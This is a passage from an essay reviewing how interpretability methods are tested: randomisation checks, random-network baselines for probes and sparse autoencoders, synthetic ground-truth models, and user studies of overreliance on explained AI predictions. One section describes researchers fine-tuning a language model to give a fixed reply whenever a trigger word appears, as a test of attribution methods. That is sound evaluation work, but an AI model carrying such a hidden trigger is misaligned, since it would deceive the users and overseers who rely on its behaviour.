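Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising only the top layers should leave much of a map unchanged. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map leaves it blank before and after randomisation. This is a good objection to tests that randomise only some of the layers, but a weaker defence of Guided Backprop, whose maps stayed almost the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the whole network.

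A small adjustment can also be enough for a saliency method to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients for all the labels, not just the chosen one, and uses the comparison to zero out some features. Existing methods pass with this change, though the paper says only that it "possibly" improves the maps.

Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. The digits example suggests that even "necessary" is too strong for any single dataset. But a failure is informative whatever its cause, because it means the map looks about the same for these images whether or not the network has learned anything. A pass shows only that something in the map changed, and a map of pure noise would also change.

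### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. A scan covers many small regions, and some will look significant by chance unless the analyst corrects for the number of tests.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025; ICML 2026) argue that research on neural networks has also produced spurious findings like the apparent brain activity once detected in a dead salmon. In a small demonstration, they gave the language model BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged its internal activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple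 classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

The likely reason is that activations computed with random weights still carry information about the words in a sentence. A sentence with "awful" in it produces different activations from one with "superb", so the probe can learn to tell them apart even though BERT has not.

Méloux and colleagues propose testing every finding against randomised networks. The analyst computes the same statistic, such as the probe's accuracy, for the trained network and for $B$ random ones, and then calculates

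$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

This test used 1,000 sentences and 20 random networks. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks. When the probes predicted parts of speech from 500 sentences, the middle layers still stood out from the random networks, though by much less than in the comparison with guessing.

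The sentiment result is weaker evidence against BERT than it sounds. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer has to beat all 20 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If even one random network does as well, $p$ rises to 0.095. The trained network's lead grew in the later layers, and a larger test might have confirmed it. Testing all twelve layers of this version of BERT also calls for a correction for multiple tests, as the salmon example showed, and the simplest correction would require at least 239 random networks.

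### Several explanations for the same evidence

Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network "a very low bar". They think the underlying problem is that the evidence often fits several explanations equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values always produce different data. Suppose a network has two pathways, A and B, and each is enough to produce the answer. An explanation that includes only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, as does one that includes only B. More examples of the same behaviour would not distinguish between the two explanations.

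The three copied-feature models described earlier have the same problem, since no amount of real data can reveal which one is inside the box.

Méloux and colleagues point out that the effect of switching off a given component in a given way is identifiable, meaning it has a single answer, but whether the mechanism is located in that component is not. By the same reasoning, fixing the model and the background determines an applicant's marginal Shapley value for debt, but may not determine a single "reason for the refusal".

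The argument is still informal. Méloux and colleagues say that identifiability remains "just a conceptual analogy" until researchers state their questions as formal estimation problems. The random BERT result does not depend on this argument, since the words in the reviews are enough to explain why the probe succeeded.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, called a latent, corresponds to a concept the language model uses.

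In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025; ICLR 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. To score a latent, they had another language model describe it from the passages that activated it most. They then gave that model passages with certain words marked and had it judge, from the description, whether the marks were in the right places.

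In many settings, trained and random models had similar description scores and similar results on standard measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations. The description scores fell to about chance only in a further control, which gave a word new random numbers each time it occurred. This suggests that the random models scored well because they normally give a word the same starting numbers every time, so a latent can respond to that one word and be very easy to describe. For example, one latent from an untrained model responded to "papers", while one from the trained model responded to words such as "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

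Another measure did separate the models. It was the entropy of a latent's activity over different words,

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w,$$

where $p_w$ is the share of the activity that falls on word $w$. A latent that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models entropy rose in the later layers, while in the random models it tended to stay low.

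Heap and colleagues found that a high average score for a sparse autoencoder is poor evidence that its latents reflect what the model learned. The salmon problem therefore affects methods that look inside a model as well as attributions. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They tested one family of models, and the random versions of the smaller ones scored noticeably worse than the trained versions.

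In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders can find planted features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. One type recovered 43 per cent of the planted features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features in them.

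On real language models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had random parts frozen or held close to their starting values:

| Score | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ease of description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching latents to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output in a targeted way | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These versions were not entirely random. In one, training could move each dictionary direction until its cosine similarity with its random start fell to 0.8, so the direction could have a learned component up to 0.6 times its length. Even so, the small differences make it hard to treat a high score as a sign that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

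### Models built with a known answer

Researchers can plant an answer much more securely if they build the model by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small neural networks so that each one carries out a single known rule. They then measured the average squared error of several attribution methods:

| Rule | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
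|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| Logical AND | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 |

Every method handled the weighted sum, but none got all four rules right. Shapley sampling, which averages over random feature orders, and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values. If they used the same baseline, the gap between 0.055 and 0.470 comes from approximation error, and the exact values that KernelSHAP approximates would have scored much better.

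Other apparent errors in such a table may come from how the true answer is defined. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines the importance of a part as the change in output when only that part is removed. For the refused loan, this gives true answers of 24 for debt, 18 for income and 2 for history. The exact Shapley values are 18, 12 and 2, so a perfect Shapley calculation would be scored as partly wrong. The paper's test for tabular data instead lowers a feature by one of its 100 steps, which is close to measuring a gradient and so suits gradient methods better than SHAP. The paper reports significant limitations in the nine methods it tested, but a low score may mean that a method measures importance differently.

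Tests with known answers are most useful for finding plain mistakes. In one of Lee and colleagues' networks, some inputs raise the scores of all classes equally, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no attribution. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline, had an error of 62.9 on this network, while every other method had an error of zero. Captum, a popular software library, had applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, a mistake that rerunning the method would not have revealed. Moving the step to the right place reduced the error to zero.

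### Answers planted in training data

Hand-built networks are unlike the ones people use, so some tests train an ordinary network on data with a planted clue. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to give one fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They made two versions, one of which obeyed the trigger more reliably, and measured the share of the attribution that fell on that word:

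| Method | More reliable version | Less reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

Removing one word at a time suits this task perfectly because a single word decides the reply. If the trigger appeared twice in a prompt, removing either copy alone would change nothing, so the method would give both copies a score of zero. The scores in the right-hand column are harder to interpret. They may be low because the methods failed or because that model's reply depended on other words too.

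The same doubt arises with images. Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds and trained a convolutional network to recognise the shapes. When the backgrounds were unrelated to the shapes, about 95 per cent of the attribution fell inside the shape. When certain shapes usually came with certain backgrounds, only about half fell there. The attributions changed when the network could use the background as a shortcut, which is evidence in their favour. A vision transformer, another kind of network, put only about 70 per cent inside the shape even with unrelated backgrounds. Lee and colleagues suspect that it attended more freely to the background, but a fault in the attributions would produce the same result.

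Many benchmarks assume that the network uses the planted clue. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) puts circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shapes as the correct explanation. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tables with 20 features, calculates the correct attributions from the formula behind the labels, and scores only cases that the network classifies correctly. That restriction helps, but a network can classify a case correctly without following the formula, so an attribution that disagrees with the formula may still describe the network accurately. Testing whether attributions can recover causes in the world requires separate simulations.

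If a method fails on a hand-built network by a definition it was meant to satisfy, the method is wrong or badly implemented. Passing is much weaker evidence about a method, because results on one network may not carry over to another. For example, every method in Lee and colleagues' table passed on the weighted sum, but this did not predict how each would do on features that cancel.

### Deleting features and retraining

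The correct attributions for an ordinary network are unknown, so researchers check attributions against the model's behaviour. A deletion test removes features in order of importance and records how fast the prediction falls. An insertion test starts from an uninformative input, such as a blurred image, and adds the features back in the same order.

In the loan example, deleting debt, then income, then history takes the estimated risk from 52 to 28, 22 and 20. If a chart wrongly put income first, the risk would go from 52 to 34, 22 and 20. The correct order makes the risk fall faster, so the average is 30.5 instead of 32. But the test uses only the order of the bars. A chart with 29 for debt, 2 for income and 1 for history would score the same as the correct chart with 18, 12 and 2.

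Deletion also creates inputs unlike any in the training data. When grey squares cover part of a photograph, the prediction may fall because the picture looks strange rather than because the hidden part mattered. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds that avoids this problem. Its training images include birds without wings or beaks, so a picture with a part removed still resembles the training data. Because the birds are drawn by software, what lies behind a wing is also known, unlike in a real photograph.

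Retraining is another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applies a test that Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018. The test removes the supposedly most important pixels from all the training images and trains new classifiers on what is left. If the pixels were important, the new classifiers should be much less accurate.

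However, the new classifiers are different models and can learn to use whatever remains. If the original model uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, a correct explanation gives all the credit to $x_1$. But a new model trained without $x_1$ uses $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation fails the test. A large drop in accuracy shows that the rest of the image could not replace the information in the deleted pixels, which is a fact about the data more than about the original model.

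Because these tests measure different things, they often rank methods differently. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backprop, which does badly when the network's weights are randomised, clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in a test that covered patches of the image with a blurred copy. They therefore argue against rejecting methods on the randomisation test alone. But in a photograph of a single object, a map that outlines the object may do well in such a deletion test even if it depends little on the network, since hiding the object would lower almost any classifier's score.

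A review cited by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues counted more than 400 measures for evaluating explanations, and several studies found many of the common ones unreliable. A deletion score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), maps computed from a completely randomised network still did slightly better at deletion than maps of random noise. To show that it reflects training, a map would therefore have to score better than the untrained network's map as well as random noise.

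## Experiments on whether explanations make people accept wrong answers

The harm an explanation does depends partly on how people respond to it. A loan officer may accept a mistaken refusal because of a chart that accurately explains the model, or may ignore an inaccurate chart, which then does no harm. Testing the model cannot show how the officer will respond, so researchers run experiments in which people make decisions with and without explanations.

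### How the experiments measure overreliance

In the usual experiment, researchers randomly assign people to three groups. One group decides alone, another sees a model's prediction for each case, and the third sees the prediction with an explanation. The researchers include some wrong predictions and measure overreliance as the share of these that people accept.

Average accuracy can hide a large change in overreliance. Suppose that loan officers approve or refuse 100 applications, and that the model is right about 80 of them:

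| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions on the 80 files where the model is right | 68 | 74 |
| Right decisions on the 20 files where the model is wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Right decisions in total | 80 | 80 |
| Overreliance | 40% | 70% |

The officers are right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, but those with explanations accept 14 of the 20 wrong predictions instead of 8. In a yes-or-no task, if the model is right with probability $q$, and an explanation raises the acceptance of right predictions by $a$ and of wrong predictions by $b$, accuracy changes by

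$$qa - (1-q)b.$$

If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, and an explanation raises people's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the model is right but lowers it by 30 points when the model is wrong, the average change in accuracy is 0.8 × 0.075 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time, the same changes in behaviour would raise average accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, and the explanation would look like a success in a study that reported only the average.

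In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue that much of the earlier research had this problem. They list eight results in which explanations seemed to help people, and in all eight the AI would have done better alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, people with the AI 74.6 per cent, and the AI alone 87.0 per cent, so people with the AI would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

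Some studies include no wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation stated in the paper. The accuracy gain it reports therefore does not measure overreliance.

Some researchers also criticise the usual definition of overreliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine someone who is right 60 per cent of the time and has help from an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. It is sensible for this person to follow the AI when unsure, yet the usual definition counts doing so as overreliance whenever the AI turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better. Jessica Hullman, who studies how people use statistical information, similarly argues in a 2023 blog post that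 the usual definition fails to separate misjudging how likely the AI is to be right from making a poor decision given that judgement.

This objection is less serious when people are randomly assigned to groups that see the same wrong predictions, because any difference between the groups must come from the explanation or from chance. But more overreliance can be rational. In the table above, the explanation added six right decisions and removed six others, so whether it did harm depends on which mistakes are worse.

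### Highlighted words

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to give explanations a fair chance. They recruited 1,626 online workers and ended up with about 100 in each group. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with LIME highlighting the words that most influenced the AI. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with explanations that one of the researchers wrote or adapted from a preparation book. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, but no explanation.

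On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw LIME's highlights 88 per cent. In none of the three tasks did adding explanations make people significantly more accurate than showing them the AI's answer and confidence alone.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, explaining the AI's wrong answers lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions but raised it by 5 per cent on the book reviews. The abstract's claim that explanations increased acceptance whether or not the AI was right is therefore too general. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were easy to spot. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and 30 per cent of participants in the book task reported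 mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11 per cent in the LSAT task.

LIME's approximation errors are probably not the main reason the highlights failed to help. Bansal and colleagues also tried phrases that a researcher had picked by hand. More people rated these as useful, but they did not significantly improve accuracy either. Few participants seem to have used explanations to look for mistakes. In a sample of their written comments, 138 people mentioned using the explanation, but only 17 mentioned using it to check the AI's reasoning.

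### A model whose workings people could see

Even an exact account of a model may not help people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the model's coefficients, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

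One of the test cases was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the price it predicted was far too high. Anyone who saw the coefficients could work out that bathrooms alone accounted for $1.05 million. Yet in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients corrected the prediction less than those who did not. The same happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the size of the correction did not differ significantly between the two groups in either experiment.

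Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. In their last experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the coefficients also made better corrections in an experiment that asked for their own estimates before introducing the model.

These experiments showed people a linear model's coefficients rather than a post hoc explanation such as SHAP or LIME. People who saw a model with only two coefficients were better at guessing its output, but no better at deciding when to follow it. Since the coefficients had no approximation error, the results suggest that a more accurate attribution would not be enough to make people notice a bad prediction.

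### Clinicians and biased predictions

Trained professionals might do better than online workers. In a 2023 randomised trial in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with breathing failure from short case descriptions and chest X-rays. According to the medical news outlet The Hospitalist, 226 saw an AI's predictions with heatmaps of the areas that had influenced it, and 231 saw the predictions without heatmaps.

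Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

The clinicians' accuracy without AI was about 73 per cent. The AI changed it by these amounts, in percentage points:

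| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians with heatmaps did slightly better with both kinds of model, but the heatmaps did not significantly reduce the damage from the biased one. The trial is good evidence that heatmaps failed to protect clinicians from a biased model, but it is not evidence that heatmaps made them more likely to accept its mistakes.

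The researchers had tried to make the fault obvious, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they expected clinicians to notice it and stop relying on the model. Without heatmaps, accuracy fell mostly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that patients did not have, and adding heatmaps did little to prevent this. The trial was an online survey, so clinicians could not examine the patient or order another test. They might catch more mistakes on a ward, although they would have less time to study a heatmap.

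*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a smaller study in which saliency maps had almost no effect on specialists' average accuracy. The 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The maps could still have improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, as in the loan example. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

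### Opposite results on two tasks

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of help on visual puzzles and LSAT questions. Each group had 20 university students, who answered ten questions. The AI was right on six and wrong on four. The explanations in this table are short texts by language models:

| Task | Help | Accepted right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions |
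|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Prediction and explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles | Prediction and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT | Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT | Prediction and explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The puzzle results are only tentative evidence against explanations. Students who saw explanations corrected about 13 of 80 wrong predictions, compared with 30 of 80 for students who saw how probable the AI considered each possible answer. However, the overall difference in correction rates between the four groups with AI help was not statistically significant (*p* = .055), and Cohen and colleagues call the pattern descriptive. The groups also saw predictions from different models, so one group's wrong answers may have been more tempting than another's.

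A low correction rate also does not necessarily show overreliance, because to correct a prediction, a student had to reject the AI's answer and find the right one. Students who worked without AI solved only 24.6 per cent of the puzzles, so someone who ignored the AI completely would still have failed to correct most of its mistakes.

On the LSAT questions, participants accepted right predictions and corrected wrong ones more often when they saw explanations. Accuracy rose from 48.5 per cent with the prediction alone to 72.5 per cent with the explanation. The paper reports the same test statistic for correction rates and for accuracy, so one is probably a copying error, but pairwise tests also found a significant gain in accuracy. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem better than a visual one. The two tasks also used different AI models, so the experiment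 can't establish why their results differed.

Another study, with 27 students, separated the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. The students solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. The heatmap was a form of feature attribution, made by covering parts of the puzzle and recording how much the model's output changed.

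| | Alone | After prediction | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The explanations made the students more confident but no more accurate, which is a sign of overtrust. But they did not measurably increase overreliance. In the cases analysed, when the AI was wrong, students were right about a third of the time both before and after they saw the explanation.

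### When checking becomes cheaper

The best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from five maze studies with 731 online participants, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. It explained each suggestion by highlighting a path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

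The highlighted path made no notable difference on small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the largest ones (50 by 50 squares). Small mazes take little effort to solve without help, whereas following the highlighted path through a large maze takes much less effort than finding the way alone.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then directly varied how much effort checking took. When they replaced the coloured line with written directions ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the line, and about as many as with no explanation. When they coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.

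They explain these results as a weighing of costs and benefits. In a simplified form, suppose that the AI is wrong with probability $p$, that a right answer is worth $b$ more than a wrong one, and that checking costs $c$ but always finds and corrects a mistake. Checking is then worthwhile if

$$pb > c.$$

An explanation reduces overreliance if it lowers $c$ enough. A larger reward should also reduce overreliance, because it raises $b$. In the fourth study, the reward for a right answer was either 1 cent or 50 cents. With a 20 per cent chance of a mistake, checking was therefore worth either 0.2 cents or 10 cents. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was larger.

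These studies show that explanations do not have to increase overreliance. But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because a wrong suggestion always came with an error that anybody could see. When a model wrongly refuses a loan, by contrast, the chart explaining its decision can look just like the chart for a correct refusal.

### Whether an attribution lets people check the answer

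Fok and Weld generalize from the maze result, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. On this view, a faithful account of how the model works is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good decision about a single case. For example, a path through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit in some other way.

Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed people to check the answer, and in all five the people and the AI together did better than either alone. Twenty others used feature importances or attribution maps, which Fok and Weld judge did not allow people to check the answer. None of these twenty explanations clearly led to the same improvement. The pattern fits their claim closely, but they classified the studies themselves after the results had appeared,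 so it is weaker evidence than Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments.

Whether a reader can use an explanation to check an AI's answer depends on the question as well as the explanation's format. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm, the reader can verify the answer at once because the highlighted words contain it. If the question is whether a film review is positive and the AI highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still cannot tell whether the answer is right, since the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

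A loan chart is much closer to the film review. An attribution of 18 points for debt describes how the model arrived at 52 per cent, but the officer wants to know whether the applicant will repay. The chart doesn't verify this, and even a perfect model couldn't predict repayment with certainty. To check the refusal, the officer would have to reassess the application, which takes about as long with the chart as without it.

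An attribution can still reveal that a model has a bad reason for its answer, as in Fok and Weld's example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer because of a mark outside the lung. They see two obstacles to catching mistakes this way. A model can be wrong for a reason that seems sensible, in which case the attribution gives people no cause to suspect a mistake. Because a model can also be right for a bad reason, a person who rejects its answer may reject a correct one. Even a reader who avoids both problems has to solve the case without help.

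The biased heatmaps in the JAMA trial gave clinicians a good opportunity to spot a bad reason, but made little difference. A highlighted bone shows that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, but the patient may still have pneumonia. The blue line in the maze was more useful because it showed that the suggested exit was wrong.

Attributions might be more useful for finding errors in the data. An unusually long bar for debt could lead a loan officer to look at the file and find that somebody had typed an extra zero. The officer could then correct the entry and rerun the model. This would be a real check, but it relies on the original documents, and none of the experiments above tested this use.

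### Why people accept wrong answers

One proposed cause of overreliance is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. If so, they should accept more of its predictions, both right and wrong, whatever the explanation contains. The results for beer reviews and LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment fit this, but the maze results do not, because overreliance was about the same with written directions as with no explanation. A direct test has to change what an explanation contains without changing how it looks, as experiments with false or numerical explanations do.

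The account based on the cost of checking has better support, because Vasconcelos and colleagues directly varied the cost and the reward and registered most of their predictions in advance. Two predictions failed in the first study. The highlighted path did not reduce overreliance on medium mazes, and its effect on the largest ones did not clearly depend on how much people like demanding mental work. The JAMA trial is also hard to reconcile with this account, since glancing at a heatmap takes little time and the researchers considered the fault obvious. Perhaps the clinicians did not understand the heatmaps, or making the diagnosis alone still took too much effort. But if the cost is estimated only after the result is known, the account can be made to fit almost any result.

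Explanations may also confirm what people already believe. Fok and Weld suggest that people feel reassured by an attribution that matches their intuitions and explain away one that doesn't. A loan officer who distrusts debt would find a long bar for debt in an attribution chart convincing for reasons unrelated to the model. To test this, researchers need to record people's beliefs before showing them the explanation.

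Cohen and colleagues studied 27 students. When the AI disagreed with a student's first answer, the least confident students switched to the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time, and the most confident did so 35.9 per cent of the time. Prior beliefs influenced how the students treated the AI, but this difference appeared before they had seen any explanation, so it does not show that explanations confirm beliefs.

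The apartment experiments suggest that distraction is another cause. A note about the unusual layout did not make the model easier to understand, but it almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients. If distraction is the problem, a warning about an unusual case may help more than a longer explanation.

### Short tasks and unmeasured beliefs

Most of these experiments were short. The review tasks took about 13 minutes on average, and participants found out immediately whether each answer was right. A loan officer may have to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The AI was also wrong often, in 16 to 40 per cent of cases in the tasks by Bansal, Vasconcelos, Cohen and their colleagues. People who rarely encounter a mistake at work might check less often than the participants did.

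The amount of overreliance in an experiment also depends partly on how much the researchers pay participants. Offering a reward of 50 cents instead of 1 cent changed behaviour in the mazes. Loan officers and doctors have more at stake, but they also have other work to do. The results are therefore better evidence about differences between explanations than about how often professionals accept wrong predictions.

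Overreliance is also an imperfect measure of overtrust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time. People can also trust a model more without following it more closely. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the model with two visible coefficients than in the one with eight hidden coefficients, but they followed both equally closely.

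Few of these experiments measured whether people believed the explanation itself. A loan officer might overturn a mistaken refusal and still tell the applicant that debt added exactly 18 points. That would count as a success in an experiment, because the officer rejected a wrong prediction. A better way to test belief in the chart would be to ask the officer how far the estimated risk would fall, on average, if the applicant's debt were replaced with other people's debts. The correct answer in the loan example is 24 points, so an officer who answers 18 has misread the chart, regardless of the loan decision.

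## Experiments that alter the explanation people see

A loan officer who understands the 18 points for debt should be able to pick out a correct description of them from several wrong ones. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) used this kind of test with QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. They showed explanations for invented patients to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Some explanations were SHAP charts, and the others came from Occlusion-1, a simpler method that gives one feature the value of a healthy patient, leaves the rest alone and reports how far the risk changes. Occlusion-1 is much like the rerun in the loan example, which gave 24 points for debt when the Shapley value was 18.

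After each explanation, participants chose one of four descriptions of what its percentages meant, so a guess had a 25 per cent chance of being right. Converted from the odds in the paper, the chances of a right answer were about:

| | SHAP | Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 32% | 24% |
| Medical students | 24% | 39% |

Only the 39 per cent was clearly better than guessing, although every explanation came with a note on how to read its percentages. Most participants didn't know what the length of a bar measured, but they could see which bar was longest. In at least three cases out of four, 72 per cent of the public and 86 per cent of the students correctly named the feature that mattered most.

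The wording of the options may partly explain the SHAP result. The correct option called the percentage "a representative importance", which is vague. One of the wrong options called it the portion of the risk associated with the feature, which is how many people would loosely describe a Shapley value. However, the correct option for Occlusion-1 was much plainer, and the public did no better with it.

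Rago and colleagues also presented the Occlusion-1 figures as sentences instead of a chart. The public rated the sentences as easier to understand, while the medical students rated the two formats about the same. For one patient with a predicted risk of 31.9 per cent, the text gave the effect of difficulty swallowing as 30.793 per cent and that of age as 28.743 per cent. All six figures add up to 108 per cent, more than three times the predicted risk, because each describes a separate change to the patient's file. A reader could therefore find the sentences clear and still mistake the figures for shares of the risk.

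### Attributions with planted errors

Every explanation in that experiment was correct for its method. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of errors by asking 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort line graphs into two classes. Each graph had a highlighted stretch that looked like a feature attribution. The researchers had built the graphs and the classifier, so they knew which stretch decided the class. The highlight overlapped with that stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the participant's group.

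Participants practised on 20 graphs and saw the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted its answers for another 20 without feedback. The graphs had no everyday meaning, so participants could not rely on common sense, as people can with a photograph of a bird.

Predictions were less accurate at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100 per cent, but no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether small errors do any harm. The errors reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 50 find the rule and get 90 per cent right, while the others guess and get half right. The group's average is 66 per cent. If a flawed explanation halves the number who find the rule, the average falls only to 58 per cent, even though ten more people are now guessing.

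Even with correct highlights, only some people predicted well above chance. When asked what pattern the AI used, some participants who had predicted accurately gave the wrong one. A lender that replaced an approximate attribution with an exact one could therefore still leave many readers without a usable understanding of the model.

The finding most relevant to overtrust comes from an exploratory analysis, in which participants' ratings of the explanations and of their own understanding correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. In ordinary use, people rarely know how correct an explanation is, so they cannot tell whether to rely on their feeling of having understood.

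These percentages do not show how much error is acceptable in a SHAP estimate. The experiment varied the highlight's position, whereas a poor SHAP estimate usually lists the right features with the wrong bar lengths. A chart that gives debt 11 and income 20, instead of 18 and 12, might mislead people in ways this experiment could not detect.

### Empty and false explanations

Researchers can test whether people respond to the mere presence of an explanation by giving them one that contains no information. The idea comes from an experiment that Langer and colleagues ran at a library photocopier. When a researcher asked to go first with five pages, 60 per cent of people agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, 93 per cent agreed. When the researcher gave a real reason, being in a rush, 94 per cent agreed.

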